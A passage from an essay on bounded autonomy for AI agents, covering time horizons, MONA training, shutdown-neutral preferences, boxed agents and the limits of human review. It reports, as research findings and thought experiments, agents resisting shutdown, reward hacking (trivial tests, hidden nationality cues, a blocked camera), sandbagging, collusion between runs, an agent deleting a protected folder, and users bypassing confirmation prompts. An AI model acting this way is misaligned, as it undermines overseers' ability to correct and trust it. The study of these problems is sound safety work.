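With k = 10 and r = 3, an agent with 12 steps would produce 6 units if it gathered resources first and 12 if it didn't. With 20 steps, it would produce 30 units if it gathered first and 20 if it didn't. If gathering takes only one step, gathering increases output in any run of two steps or more.

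A short horizon rules out slow acquisitions, however valuable, because an agent can't benefit from a ten-step project in a nine-step run. The agent can still benefit from quick ones. If it finds an administrator's password in a folder, it may need only one step to use it, and the password could save time even in a five-minute run.

The calculation assumes that the agent values only output from its own run. If it also values what happens afterwards, n is the length of its horizon, which a timeout doesn't shorten. Conversely, an agent whose run never ends can have a short horizon if it values each step's output, say, 15% less than the previous step's. Gathering for ten steps to triple its output would be worth 3 × 0.85^10, or about 0.6 times as much as working from the start, so it would have no reason to gather.

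*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar that depends on the horizon in a similar way. In the theorem, an agent faces an unfamiliar situation where one option is to shut down. For each set of rewards that favours shutting down, swapping two of the rewards gives a set that favours carrying on, but only if the agent discounts the future very little.

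Even an agent with a short horizon can have a reason to resist being stopped early. Suppose an engineer is about to interrupt a 60-minute run after 35 minutes, and the agent could disable the stop button in one minute. Disabling it would give the agent 24 more minutes of work it values. The agent has no reason to resist the timeout at 60 minutes, because it doesn't value anything after that. Researchers have seen some frontier models resist shutdown in artificial tests, though Thorstad argues this is weak evidence about situations where the stakes are catastrophic.

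### Bounded services

Drexler proposes building advanced AI as a collection of services rather than a single agent with long-term goals. One service might translate a book, another might design a part, and others might develop new services. Each would deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler argues this could work at any level of intelligence, since even a superintelligent translator could have the goal of translating one book.

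All three bounds matter. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery could serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess. The result is small and the game ends, but more computing power might always improve the next move, and other finite goals can absorb unlimited effort in the same way. A limit on resources would forbid the extra machinery, and a limit on time would make most of it useless.

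The proposal assumes that people can divide nearly all practical work into bounded tasks. It also assumes that developers will train systems to avoid wasted effort, including planning unrelated to the task. Both assumptions are plausible for translation but less so for a job such as running a company, where much of the work is deciding what to do next.

Drexler accepts that some systems could be unsafe. In his example, a system with internet access and the goal of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power grid. He also expects people and organisations that use bounded services to keep pursuing money and power themselves, so a safe service could still help someone with an open-ended goal.

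### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, try to remove the incentive to seek power through the agent's physical surroundings. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI (short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works in episodes:

1. The operator starts an episode, and the door locks.
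2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
3. The agent chooses its text to maximise its total reward for that episode only.
4. If someone presses the button to open the door, the agent gets zero reward for any remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens.

The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards are fixed. It could persuade the operator to buy it a thousand computers, but they would arrive too late to increase its reward. It has a reason to keep the operator in the room, because it loses reward if the operator leaves early, but a time limit ends the episode anyway.

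The agent also has to believe that the outside world can't affect its rewards. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might instead believe its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that would later change that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen.

Their solution makes the agent favour theories that need less memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that tracks both the room and the outside world should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Given this assumption, they prove that the probability of the agent eventually settling on a harmless theory approaches 1 as the penalty for using memory gets stricter.

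The proof's result holds only eventually, so it doesn't cover the agent's early behavior. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn that an open door means no more reward before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but their argument for this is informal. The proof also assumes that no information leaks from the room, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the true description of the world is among the theories the agent considers. The last assumption makes the agent impossible to build in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

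Today's agents are in nearly the opposite situation, since they send emails and change files throughout a run. The company could imitate the room by limiting its agent to printing a list of files to delete, which an engineer would deal with after the run. That would copy the physical arrangement, but the agent might still care what the engineer did with the list.

### Training one step at a time

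Developers have more direct influence over an agent's horizon during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high reward. It usually gets credit for an action's immediate reward plus the rewards that follow in the task, so it can learn to take an action that makes cheating easier ten steps later, even if no overseer understands the connection.

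Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the later rewards. In their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent learns from this sum at each step:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take steps that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they are worthwhile. The agent has no incentive to prepare a cheat for a later step, because it gets no credit for what the cheat achieves.

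Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both and changing only the training horizon. The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. The third used a much simpler agent that moved boxes on a grid.

| Task | What the agent learned from ordinary training | What it learned from MONA |
|---|---|---|
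| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them | To write better code, as measured by separate tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | To decide about as well as possible without the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole that a camera is watching | To block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in | To push in one box |

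In the loan task, the researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances more critically when the teacher was English. The summary never mentioned nationality, but the agent's later decision depended on it.

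In the programming task, MONA's agents earned less training reward than agents given ordinary training, but they wrote better programs. A developer who looked only at the training reward would have wrongly chosen ordinary training.

In the box task, the agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers gradually lengthened its horizon. But when the overseer's predictions were inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. In many cases, an intermediate horizon let the agent perform well without cheating.

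MONA depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the score depended on that later decision. The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible without waiting to see whether it works.

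The overseer must also be able to judge a single step, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that returns the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend making each step too small to contain an unacceptable action. For the repository agent, a step might be one proposed deletion rather than a whole command, since a single command could delete everything.

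The researchers designed these small experiments to make cheating possible, and they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and correct most cheating. But the experiments do show that the same reward can teach an agent to cheat or not, depending on the time horizon used in training. Only a developer can use this method. A company that rents an agent can give it a one-hour timeout, but it can't change the horizon the agent was trained with.

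### Preferences between runs of equal length

Thornley's proposal tries to make the agent neutral about when its run ends, without changing its horizon. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips would prefer a one-hour run that makes ten paperclips to a one-hour run that makes five. But it would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, even if the two-hour run made a million.

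Having no preference between the two runs, in Thornley's sense, means choosing between them at random, which differs from valuing them equally. If an agent valued them equally, one extra paperclip in the longer run would make it prefer that run, and it might then resist being stopped after an hour. Thornley wants the agent to have no preference however much either run is improved.

Real agents can't choose exactly how long they will run, but they can make a long run more or less likely. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, the agent will ignore those probabilities. It will act roughly as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at any moment.

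For example, suppose a run will last either one or two hours, and the agent can work normally or first spend some time disabling the off switch:

| Choice | Paperclips if the run lasts one hour | Paperclips if it lasts two | Chance of two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Disable the switch first | 8 | 18 | 90% |

An ordinary agent would disable the switch because that raises the expected number of paperclips from 11 to 17. Thornley's agent would instead add up the paperclips for each possible run length without weighting them by probability. The total is 30 for working normally and 26 for disabling the switch, so it would work normally. Disabling the switch yields fewer paperclips at either length, and the agent ignores the fact that it makes the longer run more likely.

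Unlike a short horizon, this deals with the engineer who interrupts a run after 35 minutes. But it does less than a short horizon to prevent resource gathering. Take the earlier example in which ten steps of gathering triple an agent's output, and suppose the run could last 10 or 30 steps. Gathering first would produce 0 units in the shorter run and 60 in the longer one, while working normally would produce 10 and 30. Gathering has the higher total, 60 against 40, so Thornley's agent would gather resources. It would let someone switch it off, but it could do a lot of harm first.

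Thornley argues that the necessary preferences are simple enough to train reliably, whereas an agent trained to do whatever people want, or never to resist shutdown, must learn complicated human preferences. The training method lowers the agent's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and prevents it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent therefore does best by choosing a length at random and doing as well as it can in the time available.

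*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that collect coins on a small grid and can press a button to delay their shutdown. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, where choosing two run lengths equally often would score 1. An agent that chose the same length 79% of the time would also score about 0.75, so the agents were less neutral than their score may sound. They collected 74% to 75% of the coins available for the length they chose, which was 11% to 18% better than agents with ordinary training. A language model did better on a written version of the task, scoring 0.96 for neutrality and 1 for usefulness, but it only had to choose from five described plans.

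Thorstad objects that longer runs are often worth having. If pressing the button gives an agent time to collect a thousand more coins, a neutral agent will still press it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best result for the run length it chose. They designed it this way because rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs.

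How much this neutrality matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the agent decides, neutrality could waste a lot of valuable work. Under bounded autonomy, the principal decides and the harness enforces the limit, so neutrality does much less harm. The remaining drawback is that the agent may not ask for more time when the work deserves it, and a person would have to notice that more time is needed.

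The agent also might not stay neutral. Someone could exploit gaps in its preferences by offering a series of trades that leaves it worse off, which might give it a reason to fill the gaps. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it. This also assumes that training can make the agent stick to its plans.

### Why short training may not produce short-sighted agents

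Suppose a developer trains two agents on one-hour programming tasks. One cares only about passing the tests within the hour, and the other wants the code to stay in good condition for years. Both fix the bug and get full marks. Training rewards what they do, so it gives the developer no reason to prefer the first agent to the second.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive to learn multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't cheat. A model may already have a "character" from other training and act on it even when the latest training doesn't reward it. Drexler would reply that planning for the distant future wastes effort, so training should remove it. That works only if the planning lowers the agent's reward, and a long-term goal that makes no difference during a one-hour task barely lowers it.

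There is some reason to expect habits from training to carry over to new situations. Krakovna and Kramar's argument assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad rejects this assumption, arguing that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone even if they have never seen one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to an earlier theorem: knowing how an agent would behave under most possible values doesn't tell us much about how a particular agent will behave.

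These objections make it less likely that agents acquire arbitrary goals, but they don't show that the goals will be short-sighted. An agent trained on one-hour tasks might learn to ignore everything after the hour, or it might learn to finish whatever it starts, which would give it a reason to keep going when the hour is up. A developer could test for this by letting an agent give up a little of its score for a benefit after the run. If the agent often accepted, its horizon would be longer than its run. Refusal would be weaker evidence of a short horizon, because the agent might have realised it was being tested.

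### Goals that reach past the run

Sometimes the long horizon comes from the principal's instructions. An agent told to "increase sign-ups over the next year" has a reason to care about the next year, even if the harness will stop it in an hour, while an agent told to "send this message to these 200 customers" does not. A company that wants a short horizon should therefore describe the work to be done in the run and leave the longer-term aim to a person.

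But a short horizon also removes a reason to be careful. An agent that cared only about the next hour would have no reason to protect the yearly accounts scripts, because deleting them might cause no trouble for months. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which their boxed agent threatens to cause damage outside the box unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care about the outside world. They think the danger is limited, because the agent can act only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing.

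MONA partly solves this problem. The agent doesn't need to care about next year if the overseer does and approves each step accordingly. An overseer who remembered the accounts scripts, for example, would give their deletion a low score. But MONA can only be as far-sighted as the overseer, who might forget the scripts and approve deleting them.

### Helping the next run

An agent could also work towards a long-term goal by leaving notes, programs or passwords for later runs. It might do this if it cared about a result regardless of who achieved it, since later runs could continue its work. An agent that cared only about its own run would have no reason to do so unless the task required it.

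According to Drexler, separate AI systems can more easily collude against their users when there are few of them, they are similar, and they make repeated decisions that the others can see. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems, each makes a single decision without memory of earlier ones, and any of them can expose the rest. Drexler is writing about systems that answer questions, but an agent in a restart loop meets most of the conditions that make collusion easier. Every run uses the same model, has the same task and can read what earlier runs left behind. Having a different model review the work and deleting notes that the next run doesn't need would make collusion harder.

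A successor can be useful to an agent without sharing its goals. In the version of the loan experiment where the agent again hid nationality, the model that made the final decision was fixed, and the agent learned what kind of summary would get the right response from it. If developers score one run by how well the next run does, they may teach agents to influence their successors in the same way. They should instead judge what each run leaves behind before another run uses it.

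### Work that needs a long plan

The most obvious drawback of a short horizon is that some valuable work depends on plans whose benefits appear much later. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo played "Move 37", which experts first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to produce such a move, because a human overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance.

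In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising plan that wins is a good one. In most jobs, the reward only roughly measures what people want, and a surprising plan that scores well may be brilliant or may be cheating. Training with MONA gives up both kinds of plan, so competitors who train their agents to look further ahead may gain an advantage.

Overseers may be able to recover some of what they lose. Recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one, so an agent could still do better work than its overseer. The overseer could also ask a team of researchers or a prediction market to judge a step. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that better predictors can bring the original problem back. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to reward the cheating without knowing it.

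Drexler proposes breaking a long project into bounded tasks. People already do this, and most of the tasks in a ten-year building project take days or weeks. Someone still has to decide which tasks come next and how they fit together. If an agent does that, it needs a long horizon even if the agents working for it have short ones. If a person does it, the project can move only as fast as that person can plan.

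### Limiting abilities instead of wants

These methods would be more reassuring if developers could check what an agent had learned to want. An idea known as Bounded AI tries to avoid the need for this check by limiting what a system is able to do, rather than just what it is permitted to do, as in bounded autonomy. These limits are meant to hold even if the system is scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge of it.

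Its supporters want systems that are very good at work in one domain but lack the mix of abilities needed to cause damage that nobody could contain or interrupt. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and is extremely useful to biologists, but couldn't take over a computer network whatever its goals. When a system's abilities are less clearly limited, they also require that people be able to notice harmful effects and stop them in time. The less certain developers are about a system's abilities, the more they should rely on being able to interrupt it.

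This is convincing for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, but much less so for general-purpose agents, which are useful because they combine many abilities. The repository agent has to understand code, run commands and interpret vague requests, and those abilities would also help it find a way around a restriction. Supporters of Bounded AI recognise that useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate in some domains, including parts of software engineering.

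It would also be hard to show that a scheming system lacked an ability. Developers usually test a model to find out what it can do, but a scheming model could deliberately do badly, so the evidence would have to come from how they built it. They might, for example, train a model for drug research without material on politics or persuasion. They would also have to consider everything connected to the model, because an agent that can't do something itself may be able to call a tool or another agent that can.

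Part of the case for Bounded AI came from how uneven models' abilities were in early 2025, when a model could answer doctoral-level questions and still play noughts and crosses badly. Models can now do a much wider range of work, so developers can't rely on such gaps to keep a system safe. They would have to create the gaps deliberately and accept a less useful product.

No one has yet demonstrated a way to give a general-purpose agent limits that would hold however capable and determined it was. The company could still use a narrower tool for part of the job. An ordinary program can list every file that no code mentions, and it will never search for the payroll password, though it would still list the accounts scripts.

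## The argument that limits make oversight possible

The program's list would help only if someone read it and recognised the accounts scripts. Limits on an agent depend on people in much the same way. A limit stops the agent so that a person can look at what it has done and put things right before it does more. For this to amount to oversight, five things have to be true:

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
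|---|---|
| 1. Oversight needs moments when a person can judge an agent's work and correct it | Stopping the agent adds nothing |
| 2. Limits guarantee such moments | The agent stops, but nobody looks before it carries on |
| 3. The work done between them is small enough to judge | The reviewer has to skim or guess |
| 4. Reviewers do judge it | Approval is a formality |
| 5. Nothing irreversible happens in between | The reviewer finds the damage too late to undo it |

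A timeout can stop the agent and limit how much work it does, but it can't ensure that a person shows up, pays attention or can recall a sent email. Almost every step of the argument therefore also depends on something other than the limit.

### Whether oversight needs stopping points

A person can also watch an agent and press Escape to correct it, without waiting for a scheduled stop. In its usage study, Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers can't reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone, so someone has to assess its actions while it runs. If they are right, a review after the timeout comes too late for some errors.

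Both positions accept that a person needs a chance to step in, but neither requires the agent to stop for that. The case for stops is practical, because watching an agent works only if someone is there and notices something, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched.

The chance to intervene also does little good if the overseer can't use it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises companies to assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise needed to intervene meaningfully. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. For example, an engineer who has never heard of the accounts scripts would have no reason to stop the agent, even though they could do so at any moment.

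### Whether a limit brings a person to the work

A timeout guarantees that the agent stops, but it creates a review point only if a reviewer is available and the harness blocks the next run until they have approved the last one.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model a person who checks on several agents between other duties and is available in any given period with probability *a*. A stopped agent waits 1/*a* periods on average. If a period lasts fifteen minutes and the engineer is available in one out of four, the average wait is about an hour, twice as long as a 30-minute run. The company will be tempted to let the agent continue if nobody answers within ten minutes, but under that rule the limit guarantees only a ten-minute pause.

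Limits may also end few stretches of work. In Anthropic's usage study, the median turn in Claude Code (one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work) lasted about 45 seconds. Even at the peak in January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A one-hour timeout would therefore have ended fewer than one turn in a thousand, and nearly all opportunities for review arose in other ways.

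The timeout matters for the rare long turn, which also produces the most work to review. It probably matters more for scheduled overnight jobs, but the study measured only interactive sessions.

A limit can also be based on signs of trouble rather than elapsed time. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval and can block actions. Anthropic has set the harness to return to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This brings in a person when there is probably something to judge, whereas a timer might stop the agent during routine work.

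### How many agents one person can review

Suppose the engineer does turn up. Whether they can judge the work depends on how much there is and how many other agents are waiting. Robotics researchers dealt with a similar problem more than two decades ago, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimated how many robots one person can operate at once. They called this number the fan-out. Applied to agents, their formula is:

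agents per supervisor = (unattended time + review time) / review time

The numerator is the length of one agent's cycle of work and review, so the formula gives the number of reviews that fit into a cycle. With 30-minute runs and 6-minute reviews, the cycle lasts 36 minutes and the engineer can handle six agents. If the company shortens the runs to 15 minutes and reviews still take 6, the cycle lasts 21 minutes and the engineer can handle only 3.5. The engineer could handle six agents again if reviews took 3 minutes.

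Shorter limits therefore reduce the number of agents one person can supervise unless reviews get quicker in proportion. They will probably get somewhat quicker. Part of a review is reading what the agent did, which should take less time after a shorter run. The rest is remembering what the agent was doing and why, which may take as long as before. Suppose that recovering the context always takes 2 minutes, and that reading takes 4 minutes for every 30 minutes of the agent's work:

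| Length of run | Time per review | Agents per supervisor | Reviews in an 8-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 min 40 s | 2.9 | 180 |
| 15 minutes | 4 min | 4.8 | 120 |
| 30 minutes | 6 min | 6 | 80 |
| 60 minutes | 10 min | 7 | 48 |
| 120 minutes | 18 min | 7.7 | 27 |

Making runs longer helps less and less. The engineer can never supervise more than 8.5 agents, however long the runs are, because reading alone takes 4 minutes for every 30 minutes of an agent's work. With the shortest runs in the table, the engineer spends three-quarters of each review remembering where things stood.

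These are high estimates, because the engineer would have no time for anything else and the agents would have to finish at convenient intervals. Olsen and Goodrich also expected each interaction to take longer as the number of robots grew, since the operator would have more to keep in mind. They thought that recovering context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If every additional agent added half a minute to each 6-minute review, the engineer with 30-minute runs could handle about 4.8 agents instead of six.

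*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots a person can handle. One reason is that the unattended time depends partly on the person. An engineer who distrusts an agent will check on it after ten minutes even if the limit allows thirty.

In practice, the numbers seem to be at the lower end of the table. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed. This is one person in a company's customer story, so the example only shows that such numbers are realistic.

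Six minutes may be too short for a serious review. *Beyond Code Generation*, a survey of research, reports that a developer at Google spends about 60 minutes of active work getting an average code change through review. This is the developer's time rather than the reviewer's, but someone responsible for an agent's change would take on much of that work. With 30-minute runs and 60-minute reviews, one person can supervise 1.5 agents. The survey also describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, in which autonomous agents raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. It attributes the smaller rise in releases to review, testing and other later stages holding back the extra code.

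Minutes are also a poor measure of how much there is to review. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that people could leave a robot alone for longer if it moved more slowly. Conversely, a faster model does more in 30 minutes, so the same timeout leaves more to read. A cap on what goes into one review, such as 20 deletions or 300 changed lines, would keep each review small at any speed. The company wouldn't have to lower the cap each time it switched to a faster model, as it would with a timeout.

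### Whether reviewers pay attention

Even a small review is useless if the reviewer approves the work without looking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe users no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's figure has since risen to 97%. Anthropic's test is better evidence of inattention, because paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the classifier blocked.

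The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, and this overlap in what they missed is more troubling for human review than that gap. If a person had also reviewed every command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own code would probably do better, but they would have to do far better for reviewing single commands to add much.

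Short runs could make this worse. The testers did much worse after fifty or more prompts, and an engineer who supervises 15-minute runs has 120 reviews a day. A shorter limit makes each review easier to do well, but it also adds reviews, and the reviewer may become less careful as they accumulate. Reviews of finished work may be less tiring than permission prompts, since Claude Code's users reject its plans far more often than its individual requests. However, they may reject plans as a matter of taste.

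*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer who gets tired to check more things can reduce safety. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the problems when reviewing 20 items a day, but 30% when reviewing 100. If the 20 riskiest of those 100 items contain 60% of all problems, reviewing only those 20 catches 48% of the problems, while reviewing everything catches 30%. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind have anticipated such attacks, as well as harmless-looking summaries that encourage a reviewer to trust the system.

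#### How oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than boredom, because a person who uses an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, check its choices and foresee the consequences at the same time, using long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because reading it takes too much time or attention. One said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

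The longer-term worry is that overseers lose their skills. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are less prepared for the rare case when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". After approving the repository agent's deletions for a year, an engineer might no longer know the code well enough to recognise a wrong one. People could be getting a lot of this exposure, since the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report.

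They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, a tired reviewer's quick "yes" counts as evidence of good work. Models could then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next reviewer less careful too.

The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Anthropic's test is evidence of a decline within a session, although the testers who reached fifty prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting loss of skill comes largely from research into other uses of automation and AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' own accounts. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis, because nobody seems to have measured how the skills of people who oversee agents change over a year.

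One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives users results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new skill. The drop in attention after fifty prompts is a stronger reply, because experienced users see the most prompts.

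#### What experienced users do

Anthropic's usage study offers a more hopeful interpretation of how people change with experience. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, even though they tend to stop approving each action. If they had stopped caring, interruptions would probably fall. But interruptions may also rise because experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and because users who no longer approve each action have more occasions to interrupt.

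The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to give it missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a limit could have dealt with those problems.

People also seem to be less involved as the work gets harder. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents on its models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes misclassified calls with no human involvement as having some.

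All of this evidence comes from one company's products between late 2025 and early 2026, and the Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about programming, where people can test the results. Users' habits have also changed since then. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic's August announcement, and the automatic classifier has since become the default for most individual users. The blogger Changkun reports that some people injected code into Claude's desktop app to bypass its confirmations. Many users no longer approve each action, and the end of the run is the main opportunity left for human review.

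#### Making reviews work

How a system involves people affects what they catch. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents operating live websites, using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions when the strategy centred on a plan, but once a problematic action was visible, these strategies didn't improve participants' success at intervening to the same extent. Interviews suggested that to step in, participants needed to see that a moment called for their judgement, as well as have the controls.

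One weakness of timeouts is that they stop an agent without indicating what deserves attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as one batch, so the reviewer sees related changes together. For an agent cleaning up a repository, one batch might be everything it wants to delete from one folder, with the reason for each deletion. They also propose limits on reviewers, including enforced breaks, shifts, and regular periods of working without AI to maintain their skills.

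A company can check whether its reviews work, but the obvious measures are misleading. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes perceived oversight (how carefully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (what they did, such as running extra tests) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). Approval logs measure none of these well. Researchers measure effective oversight by planting a defect and seeing who finds it, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies do the same with known errors, or "canaries".

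The company could add a file that everyone needs to the agent's list of proposed deletions and see whether the engineer objects. If the engineer caught ten out of twenty such files, the engineer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That estimate is rough, but it is enough to tell a working review from one as poor as the testers' 13.6%. As Mitchell and colleagues admit, such testing is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results against the engineer rather than to shorten the list.

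### What can't wait for a review

After an agent's run, a reviewer can correct only the actions that can still be undone. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

That is a small share, but a run can contain many actions. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of runs with 100 actions would include at least one irreversible action. But the chances aren't independent, and irreversible actions must cluster. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that edits a separate copy of some code may never do anything permanent. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular agent. It is also a rough estimate, because a model judged each call in isolation and couldn't always tell real actions from tests. And because it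 doesn't come from Claude Code, combining it with the 45-second median wouldn't show how often a typical turn does something permanent.

Most irreversible actions, such as sending an email, are harmless because the principal wanted them done. But a reviewer can do nothing about the harmful ones after they happen. Although shorter runs let the reviewer find mistakes sooner, an agent can send the wrong email in the first second of any run.

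A person has to review irreversible actions before the agent takes them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. If only irreversible actions needed approval and they made up 0.8% of all actions, a person would see about 8 requests per 1,000 actions, which is few enough to read properly. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which the Singapore Consensus describes, let a person either approve an action or take control and change its details before it happens.

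Something must first identify an action as irreversible. The harness can do this easily for a tool that only sends email, but it is much harder for a command line, where the same command might delete a temporary file or the only copy of the company's passwords.

### Agents that ask when they are unsure

The agent itself could recognise when a decision needs a person and ask at that moment, whereas a fixed review point comes whether or not there is anything to decide. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic counts this as a form of oversight, but concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

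*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well agents choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. Many scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a folder. In one scenario, the agent is about to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it is about to delete the thumbnail permanently.

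Across ten models, making an action irreversible reduced how often the model chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points. The reduction was much larger, 78.3 to 100 points, when the user hadn't requested the action. So the models do take irreversibility into account, but some only slightly. About half of the pairs that varied reversibility or stakes also changed something else, which makes the exact figures unreliable.

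In those judgements, the model could see the action it was judging. Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, and every model asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear. In the second test, the models had to come up with the action themselves and nothing mentioned permission, but real work is like that too. A developer who tests an agent by asking "would you check with the user before doing this?" will probably get an answer that is more cautious than the agent's actual behaviour.

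The three models that Pochampally tested did far better with written rules. When a policy determined the correct decision, they were right in 97.3% to 100% of cases. This is encouraging for a company that can say in advance when it wants an agent to ask. But agents may not follow such a rule throughout a long job, since the test used single decisions with the rule in plain view. Qu and colleagues saw an agent remove a folder that carried a "do not delete" warning.

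#### Questions from several agents

Questions also take up attention that fixed reviews need. In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search the company's records for it, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of finding it. Each failure makes it more likely that the records don't hold the answer, so the next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, and at some point it is better to ask the person.

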